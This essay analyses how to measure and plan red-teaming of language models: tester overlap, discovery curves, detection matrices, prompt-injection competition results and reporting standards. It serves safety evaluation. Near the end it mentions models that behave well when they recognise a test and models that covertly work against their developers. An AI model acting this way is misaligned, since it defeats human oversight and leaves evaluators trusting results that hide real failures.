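STAR tested whether people who have experienced a stereotype are better at getting a model to repeat it, and found no statistically significant difference. About half of the attacks on each demographic group were assigned to members of that group and the rest to outsiders. Members got the model to break some rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders ($p = .10$). They got it to break the specific rule they had been told to attack in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders ($p = .30$).

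These results neither establish nor rule out an advantage for either side. The first p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 13 percentage points for the members' advantage in breaking any rule. For the assigned rule, the interval is roughly −9 to 3 points.

The evidence is clearer for people who judged the conversations afterwards. Raters who belonged to the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 38% for other raters ($p = .01$). Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 40%. The difference for stereotypes, 44% compared with 41%, could easily be chance.

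The members were stricter raters than the outsiders, and the two groups also seemed to notice different things. Weidinger and colleagues read the raters' explanations and report that members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders appeared more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark.

In red-teaming, the person who provokes an answer often also decides whether to report it. A member of the targeted group might therefore report more failures than an outsider, even if they are no better at provoking harmful answers, because they recognise harm that the outsider would miss.

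In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face a common prejudice that they are less able than graduates of universities in the capital. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express that prejudice. The participants also judged the results, rating 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call. One participant failed every time.

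Their approaches were broadly similar, and 17 of the 20 participants used some kind of role-play, partly because the researchers had given everyone the same optional templates. The details came from the participants' own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that families in some areas want only graduates of prestigious universities, and wrote a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor. Others used job interviews or blind dates. Several thought an outsider could not have asked such pointed questions.

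They may be right, but the study had no outsiders to compare them with. Kim and colleagues did find that participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successful attacks (a correlation of .49). But the study had only 20 participants, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about .06 to .77. The participants also judged their own results, so the more sensitive ones may simply have counted more answers as harmful.

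Participants also reported considerably more distress after the session than before it, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20.

Comparisons between people from different professions are even harder to find. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming a language model. If most of a field's red-teamers have similar training, we can learn little from its published results about what other people would have found.

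### Nobody seems to have published a detection matrix

A search of the research literature found no detection matrix for the red-teaming of a language model, though one may exist, perhaps in a developer's private records. The ten penetration testers who attacked the same university network are a close comparison, but their targets were ordinary computers.

*CART* (2026) uses a superficially similar design, in which seven AI models acted as attacker and judge in every combination, giving 49 runs against the same target model. But its results table has a row for each attacker and a column for each judge, and doesn't show which attackers found the same failure. The judge's feedback also guided the attacker's next attempts, and an early success could steer the search towards similar strategies. Two runs could therefore differ because of the attacker, the judge or early luck.

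Researchers could probably use existing data to build a rough matrix of which red-teamers found which failures. Ganguli and colleagues released their dataset of attacks, and their analysis linked each attack to the worker who made it. The workers chose their own topics and aimed 17,739 of the attacks at the same assistant, so they should have had many chances to find the same failures.

The main difficulty would be matching the attacks, because reviewers labelled the topics of only about 3% of them, and "Other" was a common label. The analysis would also have to allow for some workers making hundreds of attempts and others only a few. Even then, a single matrix could not separate differences in repertoire from chance. Separating them would require the same people to attack the same model again, just as the design students analysed the oven recordings a second time.

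## Does the discovery curve hold for adversarial testing of language models?

Without a published detection matrix, nobody can compare the discovery curve for language model red-teamers with the formula. But we can examine each of the formula's assumptions and work out how the estimates change when red-teaming violates it.

We can compute a discovery curve by applying one matching rule to the finished lists of any group of testers and averaging the number of distinct failures over every possible order of the testers. On this curve, each further tester adds no more new failures than the one before, because a tester who comes later has more earlier lists to duplicate. This result needs hardly any assumptions and holds even if the testers copied each other. The other assumptions affect how fast the curve flattens and whether a flat curve means that few failures remain.

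### Is there a fixed set of failures to find?

Usability researchers can keep the formula's total, $N$, roughly fixed by giving everyone the same version of a product and the same tasks, but a red-teamer can type anything. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. If every prompt that produces a harmful answer counts as a separate failure, no team will ever find a meaningful share of them.

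Security researchers have had the same argument about ordinary software. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited. Spring treats a program as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a vulnerability as a set of states in which the program violates a security policy. A general method for labelling every state as secure or insecure would have to determine how many states the program goes through, and therefore whether it ever stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program, so no method can list every program's vulnerabilities.

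The limited memory of real computers helps little in practice. Spring calculates that 3.5 gigabytes of memory can be in about $10^{8{,}428{,}839{,}878}$ different states, while a search through $10^{77}$ possibilities is already hard enough to protect encrypted data. Spring therefore advises organisations to expect another vulnerability at any time, and to put more effort into fast repairs and systems that can withstand an attack.

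The argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone can confirm that a list of flaws is complete, but it doesn't show that the list is endless. A program can have far too many states to check and still contain only three flaws. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, tried to settle this with a program that starts with 11 vulnerabilities and writes a module containing five more every time it runs, so that after $k$ runs there are $11 + 5k$, with no upper limit. But they accept that people may be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program.

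Their example also depends on how vulnerabilities are counted. The new modules come from a fixed template, so a critic could count all vulnerabilities of one type as a single flaw, leaving only a handful. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that each separately fixable component counts under the official rules for numbering vulnerabilities.

The number of broad classes of failure can therefore be finite even if the number of individual failures is not, and developers can sometimes eliminate a whole class, as Spring accepts. For example, programmers who use the safe part of the Rust language cannot write certain common memory errors.

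Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is more optimistic. In April 2026, after an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. Its reason is that people designed Firefox as a set of understandable modules.

The 271 vulnerabilities are not evidence for this. Mozilla's earlier work with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to fixes for only 22 security-sensitive bugs. The two searches may have differed in effort, but the increase suggests that one kind of tester's results may reveal little about what a stronger tester would find.

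Mozilla warns that its argument could fail if software becomes too complex for people to understand. Language models are already that complex. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that it is often hard to tell why an AI model failed, and that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. They recommend treating an unpatchable vulnerability as a class and recording each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it. A red team can reasonably try to estimate the total number of classes, but not the total number of attacks.

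The set of failures may also change during the test, because developers often retrain a model while red-teamers are attacking it. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another, and retrained the defender 12 times on attacks that had worked. The attacker's typical success rate against the current defender still rose from about 4% to 40%. The defender was a small model and each round of retraining was light, so a company's repairs might work better. But a team can't assume that each repair removes one failure from a fixed total.

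The chance that the next finding is new can be estimated without knowing the total number of failures. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to reports from ordinary users who try software before its release. If the reports are a random sample of what users encounter, the share that are singletons, meaning reports of a defect that was reported only once, is on average slightly higher than the chance that the next user meets an undiscovered defect. Red-teamers are not a random sample of users, so their singletons only indicate how likely similar red-teamers are to find something new.

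Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also stress that the estimate applies only to the software as it was when tested. If 40 of 100 reports describe the same crash at sign-in and two are singletons, the estimate is 2%. Once developers fix the crash, the users it stopped can reach pages they had never seen, and up to 40% of users could encounter a new failure there. Similarly, if a language model refuses every chemistry question, testers can't find any failures in its chemistry answers until the developer relaxes the refusals.

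### Do red-teamers work independently?

Red-teamers often learn from each other or from the same public examples, unlike evaluators who inspect an interface separately. In the 2026 prompt-injection competition, participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use against another. For several models, successes started to accumulate faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this happened because participants had discovered effective strategies and then reused them.

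If two testers each have probability $p$ of finding a failure, and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the chance that both miss it is

$$(1-p)^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Copying makes $\rho$ positive. Dividing up the work makes it negative. Suppose there are 100 failures and $p$ is 0.3, so that each tester finds 30 on average:

| | Correlation | Found together | Estimated total from their overlap |
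|---|---|---|---|
| Testers who copy | 0.5 | 40.5 | 46 |
| Independent testers | 0 | 51 | 100 |
| Testers who divide the work | −0.3 | 57.3 | 333 |

The testers who copy find the fewest failures but appear to have found 88% of them, while those who divide the work find the most but appear to have found only 17%. Dependence between testers can therefore help them find more failures and still make the estimate of the share found badly wrong.

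Prizes can raise or lower the correlation. In bug bounty programmes, companies usually pay only the first outsider to report each security flaw, which gives researchers a reason to look where others haven't. But a prize for every successful attack rewards people for repeating whatever works.

Tava rewarded its automated attacker only for success. Across three training runs, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the average difference between its attacks on the same goal shrank to 61–63% of its starting value. In two runs the attacks first became more varied, so a shorter experiment could have suggested that training increases variety. Tava didn't test any other reward, so we can't tell how much of the narrowing this one caused.

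### How many attempts make one tester?

In the discovery formula, each evaluator gets one chance to find each problem, and $p$ covers everything that happens in a session. A red-teamer may make three attempts in a session or three thousand. If each attempt has probability $q$ of revealing a failure, and attempts are independent, a tester who makes $K$ attempts finds it with probability

$$p = 1-(1-q)^K$$

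With $q$ at 1%, five testers who make ten attempts each have the same 39% chance as one tester who makes 50. Recommending a number of red-teamers therefore means little without also specifying how many attempts each should make.

Averaging success rates across prompts can also hide changes in how many prompts ever work. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. At most settings, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time, but the share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose as the randomness increased.

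As an extreme example, suppose 20 out of 100 prompts always work and the rest never do. The success rate is 20%, and repeating the prompts reveals nothing more. If each of the 100 works one time in five instead, the success rate is also 20%, but almost every prompt will work at least once in 49 attempts.

Some attack goals are also much harder to achieve than others. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that success rates follow a power law in the number of attempts. If every goal were equally difficult, each attempt would reduce the share of unachieved goals by the same proportion. Under a power law, progress eventually becomes much slower than that, as one would expect if the remaining goals are increasingly the hard ones. Unequal difficulty therefore slows the gains from extra attempts, as it does with extra usability testers.

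Red-teamers also change their approach after each reply, which the formula for $p$ ignores. Automated testers vary from run to run as well. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini attacked the same computer system 100 times, took 98 different paths and fully exploited the system in 56 runs. One run is therefore a poor guide to what such a program can find. But 100 runs are not equivalent to 100 different testers, because every run has the same model's knowledge and blind spots. The number of paths also isn't a count of vulnerabilities, since several paths can exploit the same flaw.

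### When does the average stop being useful?

Nielsen and Landauer gave every usability problem the same value when they calculated how many evaluators were worth paying for. That simplification is reasonable for a designer who wants a list of things to improve, but it works badly when one failure could do more harm than all the others together.

Suppose a model has 99 minor failures, each causing one unit of harm, and one severe failure that causes 1,000. Each tester has a 30% chance of finding any given minor failure and a 2% chance of finding the severe one. Five testers find 82% of the failures on average, but those account for only 16% of the harm, because all five miss the severe one 90% of the time.

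Finding nothing is also weak evidence of safety when a harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possibilities for the model being tested, for example that it gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 or to one in 2,000. If both rates seem equally likely before the test, getting no harmful answers from 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%. Getting one harmful answer raises it to about 61%.

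A clean result is much more informative when the harm is common. If the worse model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, the same clean test lowers the probability that the tested model is the worse one to about 7%. Cutting the odds that it is the worse model by a factor of ten takes roughly $4.6/p$ prompts with no harmful answers, where $p$ is the worse model's harm rate. That is about 460 prompts at a rate of one in 100 and 460,000 at one in 100,000.

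Better attacks can reduce these numbers. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts would lower them in the one-in-1,000 case. An attack that works 90% of the time on both models wouldn't help the team tell which one it was testing. But a red team rarely knows either rate for the failures it fears most.

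### Why successes can grow in a straight line

Two published results seem to contradict the flattening curve. In the prompt-injection competition, which drew more than 270,000 attempts, the number of successful attacks on each model grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

But the organisers counted successes rather than the distinct failures that a discovery curve plots. They removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change one word and score another success by exploiting the same weakness.

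Suppose a model has only ten weaknesses, and each attempt has a 0.3% chance of exploiting each one:

| Attempts | Expected successes | Distinct weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 10 |

The number of successful attacks grows in a straight line while the discovery curve flattens. The competition's results show a similar contrast. Roughly 1,700 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but the main rounds targeted only 37 harmful behaviours. Once the model had failed on all 37, further successes could not add a new one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 13 of the 37.

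The largest group of near-identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found contained 63 successes, which could count as 63 findings or as one underlying weakness. The straight line shows that participants were not running out of ways to succeed, which matters to anyone defending the model, but it doesn't show how many of those ways were new.

### Why more researchers can find more than their share of bugs

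The other result comes from *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), which studied 35 public bug bounty programmes. It found that the number of bugs grew as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, with an uncertainty of about 0.03. At that rate, a programme with twice as many researchers receives about 2.14 times as many bugs.

The exponent comes from comparing different programmes, and a company with more software to attack is likely to have more bugs and attract more researchers. It can't describe the averaged discovery curve of one fixed product, because on that curve each tester adds no more distinct bugs than the one before, so doubling the testers can at most double the total.

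Suppose a small programme has 100 bugs and ten researchers, each with a 5% chance of finding any given bug. They find about 40. A large programme has 1,300 bugs and 100 researchers, each with a 0.5% chance, and they find about 512. Ten times as many researchers find 12.8 times as many bugs, which gives an exponent of 1.11. But researchers in both programmes still find some of the same bugs, so in the small one the first five find about 23 and the next five add only about 17.

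The way the data were collected probably raises the exponent too. Maillart and colleagues used public records of rewards, so a researcher who reported only bugs that others had already found would probably not appear. If so, every researcher in the data contributed at least one new bug. We also can't tell from the records how often two people found the same bug if only the first received a reward.

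Returns did diminish within programmes. The typical rate of discovery fell roughly as $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since launch, so by week 16 it was about a third of its week-one level. Individual researchers also slowed down sharply. For every 100 first finds in a programme, the fitted curve gives about 28 second finds and about five fifth finds.

Maillart and colleagues think this happens because each researcher has particular skills and runs out of bugs that suit them. They may be right, and that would be a good reason to recruit new people. But researchers also leave for newer programmes, so the slowdown reflects where people chose to work as well as how many bugs they could still find. In the simplest of the study's models, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme.

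### What carries over to red-teaming

| From usability research | Does it transfer? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each further tester adds no more new failures than the one before, averaged over all orders | Yes | One matching rule must apply to all the finished lists |
| Chance that the next finding is new | With changes | It applies to similar testers attacking the same version of the model |
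| Detection probability $p$ | With changes | It needs a stated number of attempts or amount of time per tester |
| Multiplying the testers' chances of missing a failure | With changes | Testers must work separately, without sharing successful attacks |
| Estimated total number of failures | With changes | It makes sense for defined classes of failure in one version, but not for individual prompts |
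| Share of failures found as the measure of success | Not for severe failures | One miss can outweigh everything the team found |
| Five testers find 85% | No | The figure rests on a $p$ of 0.31 from usability studies, and nobody has published an equivalent for language models |

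## Which red-teamers does an assessment need, and how many?

Ten red-teamers who look in the same places can find far fewer failures than ten equally good ones who look in different places. Suppose a model has 100 failures and there are two types of red-teamer. Type A has a 0.3 chance of finding each of 50 failures and a 0.02 chance of finding each of the other 50. For type B, the chances are reversed. A red-teamer of either type finds 16 failures on average, so a company that ranked red-teamers by the number of failures they found would see no difference between the types.

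Ten type A testers find 97% of the failures that suit them ($1-0.7^{10}$) but only 18% of the rest ($1-0.98^{10}$), or 58% overall. Five testers of each type find 85% of all failures ($1-(0.7 \times 0.98)^5$). It would take 59 type A testers to find as many.

| Type A testers | Type B testers | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 9 | 1 | 69% |
| 8 | 2 | 76% |
| 7 | 3 | 81% |
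| 5 | 5 | 85% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few testers of the missing type, so a company doesn't need to know the ideal mix. But it does need more than the overlap between its own testers' findings to judge how many failures they missed. For the ten type A testers, Chao's formula, which relies on that overlap, would estimate a total of about 65 failures, when there are 100.

Mixing helps much less if the types are more alike. If the chances were 0.2 and 0.12 instead, each tester would still find 16 failures on average, but ten of type A would find 81% and five of each 83%. A company can distinguish the two situations by having a few testers of each type work independently and then comparing their lists:

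| Chances of finding the two halves | Ten of type A find | Five of each find | Agreement between two testers of one type | Agreement between two testers of different types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.02 | 58% | 85% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.2 and 0.12 | 81% | 83% | 9% | 8% |

A small trial couldn't reliably tell 9% from 8%, but a difference that small hardly matters to the company. Hvannberg and colleagues gave each usability evaluator one of two checklists. Their results fit the bottom row, since evaluators agreed no more with people who had the same checklist than with people who had the other one.

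### Which differences between people matter?

The best evidence that red-teamers have different repertoires comes from differences in their knowledge of the subject. Usability specialists who knew telephone systems noticed problems in the bank's dialogue that most other usability specialists missed, and Anthropic's staff found types of attack that were absent from the crowdworkers' 38,961 attempts. Changing the method can also help. A test with four users revealed four problems that 11 specialists had overlooked.

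The evidence on language and personal background is thinner. Kennedy and colleagues describe a challenge in late 2024 that covered bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region, but they don't report how many failures only one language group found. STAR's comparison of attackers who did and didn't belong to the targeted group was inconclusive, though members of the group judged the results more strictly. That is a reason to include them as judges as well as attackers.

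Professional training might affect which failures red-teamers find because it changes what they think the job is. The interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* suggest that practitioners' disciplines influence whether they treat red-teaming as open exploration or as classification. Those who explore may find a failure that fits no existing category, while those who classify may work through a category that others have neglected. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing what the two groups find.

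Choosing people by their past scores can make a team less varied. For the office software exercise in October 2024, the organisers recruited from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier public contest. Kennedy and colleagues report that the recruits still came from many backgrounds and disciplines. But the contest had tested only three applications, so someone good at finding other kinds of failure could have scored badly. In the example above, a contest that used only the 50 failures that suit type A would give type A testers an average of 15 points and type B testers an average of one, so the company would hire only type A.

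### Instructions also decide where people look

Rewriting the instructions is cheaper than recruiting new people. Feffer and colleagues tested how much rewriting changes the results. They took the instructions from five real exercises by organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each set to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to a person's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and a recipe for a particular poison.

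This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacking program wrote 100 attacks for each set and used them against five models with openly available weights, for a total of 22,500. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | general 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
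| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The recovery at the most specific level came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, the success rate fell with each added level of detail. One reason is that a precise request can trigger a refusal that a vague one avoids. On one heavily guarded model, attacks about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time under the general instructions but 5.3% when the instructions named the poison.

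The results for examples and definitions are less certain because the researchers didn't vary these features separately. Each of the five original texts either had them or lacked them, so the comparison is between a few organisations' texts that also differ in other ways. Definitions may also have made the attacking program more likely to refuse its task, but a person is unlikely to react that way. Withholding definitions from human red-teamers on this evidence would be a mistake.

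Feffer and colleagues conclude that the kind of harm an exercise targets matters nearly as much as the model it tests. In their analysis, a typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, these changes would raise it to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

The conclusion is fair for these three harms and five models, but it probably understates how much models can differ. Success rates varied far more across models in the 2026 prompt-injection competition.

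All the attackers in this experiment were programs, and a success rate doesn't show whether different instructions lead to different failures. Examples might raise the success rate by giving the attacker something to copy, but that could also narrow the search. We know instructions can direct people, because STAR's participants concentrated on their assigned topics. A sensible team would give some testers a named risk, let others explore freely, and compare the failures each group found.

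### Programs as red-teamers

A program can make far more attempts than a person, but it adds little to coverage if it only finds failures that others would have found. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that experts assembled from a pool of 67 known techniques with attacks that a program assembled at random from the same pool. An attack was called universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

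On two of the four main models, neither the experts nor random search produced a universal attack. On the other two, the experts produced roughly ten times as many universal attacks as random search, from half as many tries. But both approaches tended to succeed most in the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of model and dangerous area. Timm and colleagues interpret this to mean that the experts refined attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed.

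This comparison supports using a cheap random search to decide which areas need expert attention. It is much weaker evidence that experts and programs find the same failures, because it compared success rates in broad areas, and the shared pool of techniques limited how far the two approaches could differ. It also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which human red-teamers use routinely.

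One automated method can find more failures than another while searching less widely. *X-AgentRed* (2026) introduces a method for attacking AI agents that use many online services, and compares it with two others, STAC and TRACE. The new method found the most harmful scenarios, 192, and tried about three times as many different tools as STAC and nearly twice as many as TRACE. These ratios imply that TRACE tried more tools than STAC, but TRACE found only 27 scenarios and STAC found 105. A company choosing between STAC and TRACE by the number of scenarios found would pick the narrower search.

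The 400 runs in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* also show that reliability and variety can come apart. Three of the four models ran at the same randomness setting, 100 times each:

| Runs that fully exploited the target | Distinct paths taken |
|---|---|
| 85 | 48 |
| 56 | 98 |
| 25 | 69 |

The most reliable model took the fewest paths, although the least reliable one didn't take the most. The target had three deliberate weaknesses, so more varied paths couldn't help a model find more of them. Variety might be more valuable on a system with many unknown failures.

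Two of the four models reused a password from one part of the system on another in about half of their runs, and the other two never did. Extra runs of a model that never tries a technique won't replace runs of a model that does. The experiment can't show whether the models themselves caused this difference, because some could see more of their earlier work or ran for longer.

AI agents also stop at different points from people. When Lin and colleagues had agents and professionals attack the same university network, the professionals kept submitting vulnerabilities throughout their allotted time. Most of the agents ended their runs early, one in under 20 minutes. But a different agent got into the old controller that the human testers had given up on.

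No one seems to have published a count of the failures that people and programs both found in the same language model, so we can't say how many people a program could replace. For now it is safer to use both and apply the same matching rule to all their findings. In the detection matrix, each program should have one row no matter how many times it runs, just as a person who repeats a finding counts only once.

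### How many testers does it take to find one failure?

For a 95% chance that at least one independent tester finds a failure with detection probability $p$, the planning formula for the discovery curve gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works for small $p$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is then close to $-p$.

| Detection probability | Testers needed for a 95% chance |
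|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.02 | 149 |
| 1/464 | about 1,390 |

In the example with two types of tester, finding the same failure would therefore take nine testers of one type or 149 of the other. When the current testers rarely find a failure, it is usually more practical to recruit people who are more likely to find it, or to give each tester more time, than to hire more of the same type.

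The 1/464 comes from the prompt-injection competition, where one of the 464 participants discovered the most widely successful template. But a probability estimated from a single finder is very uncertain. If one of ten testers finds a failure, the obvious estimate of $p$ is 0.1, which would require 29 testers. The 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from 0.0025 to 0.45, so the number needed could be between six and about 1,200. For one finder in 464, it could be between about 250 and about 55,000.

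These estimates are also probably too high, since the calculation includes only failures that somebody has found. And the competition's participants made very different numbers of attempts, so 1/464 isn't really the chance that a typical person finds the template.

Finding every severe failure takes more testers than finding any particular one. Suppose there are 20 severe failures, each with a $p$ of 0.1, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another. A team of 29 testers has a 95% chance of finding any given failure, but only about a 38% chance of finding all 20. Raising that to 95% takes 57 testers.

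By the same formula, a small team can conclude little from finding nothing. If ten testers look for a certain failure and none finds it, they can say with 95% confidence only that its $p$ is below about 26%. With 30 testers, the limit is about 10%.

Some failures may not appear however many people take part. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish between tests and real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, $p$ is close to zero for everyone whose tests it recognises. Changing the conditions, for example by reviewing how the model behaves in ordinary internal use, would then help more than adding testers.

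### Do several outside teams count as several testers?

When measuring overlap, six people from one organisation who share notes and tools are closer to one tester with a lot of time than to six independent testers. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside organisations more access, though much of their work goes beyond red-teaming.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations.

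A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of their work, which gives each a different focus:

| Organisation | Main focus at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
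| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well the company's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help the company's researchers |

So OpenAI's four teams don't all search for the same failures. Suppose each team would have a 50% chance of finding a particular failure if it looked. If all four looked independently, the chance that at least one found it would be 94%. If only one team's assignment included it, the chance would be 50%.

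Dividing the work lets the teams examine more in the time available. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. But if the teams divide the work, their lists will provide little evidence of what everyone missed. OpenAI could get some by asking two teams to examine the same training run separately before they compare notes. Two lists would be enough to reveal a large disagreement, but the software inspection studies suggest that at least four are needed for a usable estimate of what remains.

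Teams can also share blind spots because they have the same restrictions. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the four teams can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A fifth team with the same access wouldn't find a failure that is visible only in material no outsider can see.

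Restrictions on publishing can also prevent readers from comparing teams' lists of findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. To report overlap, a developer that needs to keep findings confidential could similarly let the teams match their findings privately and publish only the counts.

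### Planning an assessment

Suppose a company wants to test a chatbot for pharmacy customers and worries that it might release private data or give dangerous advice about doses. The company should first write down what counts as a failure, who will judge it, and when two findings count as the same failure.

The company then runs a small pilot with three pharmacists and three security researchers. Having several people from each profession makes it possible to see whether the professions differ or only the individuals do. All six attack the same version of the chatbot for two days, in both areas, without sharing what they find. After matching, the company builds a detection matrix for each area. In this invented case, the results are:

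| | Private data | Advice about doses |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 24 | 20 |
| Distinct failures | 9 | 14 |
| Singletons | 2 | 11 |
| Failures with two finders | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that the next finding is new | 8% | 55% |
| New failures expected from one more similar tester | about 0.3 | about 1.8 |
| Chao's lower bound on the total | 10 | 39 |

If the company combined the areas, it would calculate a 30% chance that the next finding is new and might add testers to both. Based on the separate figures, it should spend most of the extra money on testing advice about doses. The bound of 39 is very rough because it depends on only two failures that were each found by exactly two testers.

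The company should then check who found the singletons. If all three pharmacists found several, additional pharmacists would probably find more failures. If one pharmacist found nearly all of them, the cause might be that person's unusual experience or persistence, so the company should try one or two people with a similar background before recruiting a large group.

An area where nobody found anything has no singletons, so counting them can't show whether the testers missed failures there. Before treating such an area as safe, the company could check that the same testers can find a failure of that kind by giving them an older version known to have one.

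The company also needs to choose a stopping rule before it sees the results. It might stop testing an area when the chance that the next finding is new has been below 10% after each of the last two testers. Requiring this twice makes the company less likely to stop because of one lucky result. Under this rule, private data may need only a little more testing.

Rare but severe failures need a stricter rule. For example, the company could aim for a 95% chance of catching any given severe failure that one in ten qualified testers would find. That takes 29 qualified testers, all looking for severe failures. If the company can hire only ten, the chance is 65%, and it should report that figure instead of implying that it met the target.

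### What to report

Readers need enough information to judge the search as well as its results. A useful report would give:

- the version of the model, and the safeguards, tools and other software around it;
- the number of testers, their relevant experience, how the organisers chose them, and how much time and how many attempts each had;
- the instructions, or a description of them if publishing the text would be dangerous;
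- the definition of a failure, the method of judging success and the matching rule;
- whether testers shared attacks, and which programs took part;
- the detection matrix for each risk area, or at least the number of failures with one finder, two finders and so on;
- the estimates with their ranges, the stopping rule, and whether the team met it;
- the areas nobody tested, the access the developer refused, and any redactions that affected the conclusions.

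Feffer and colleagues list 13 features of instructions that a report can describe when the instructions themselves must stay secret. These features include length, examples, definitions of harm, the testers' expertise, time limits and payment. Transluce plans to follow a published standard, AEF-1, for the conditions imposed on outside teams. It will also say which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

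Developers have good reasons to keep some attacks secret, but they can usually still publish a detection matrix, with testers labeled by letter and failures by number. Readers can then calculate how much the testers' findings overlap without learning how any of the attacks work.
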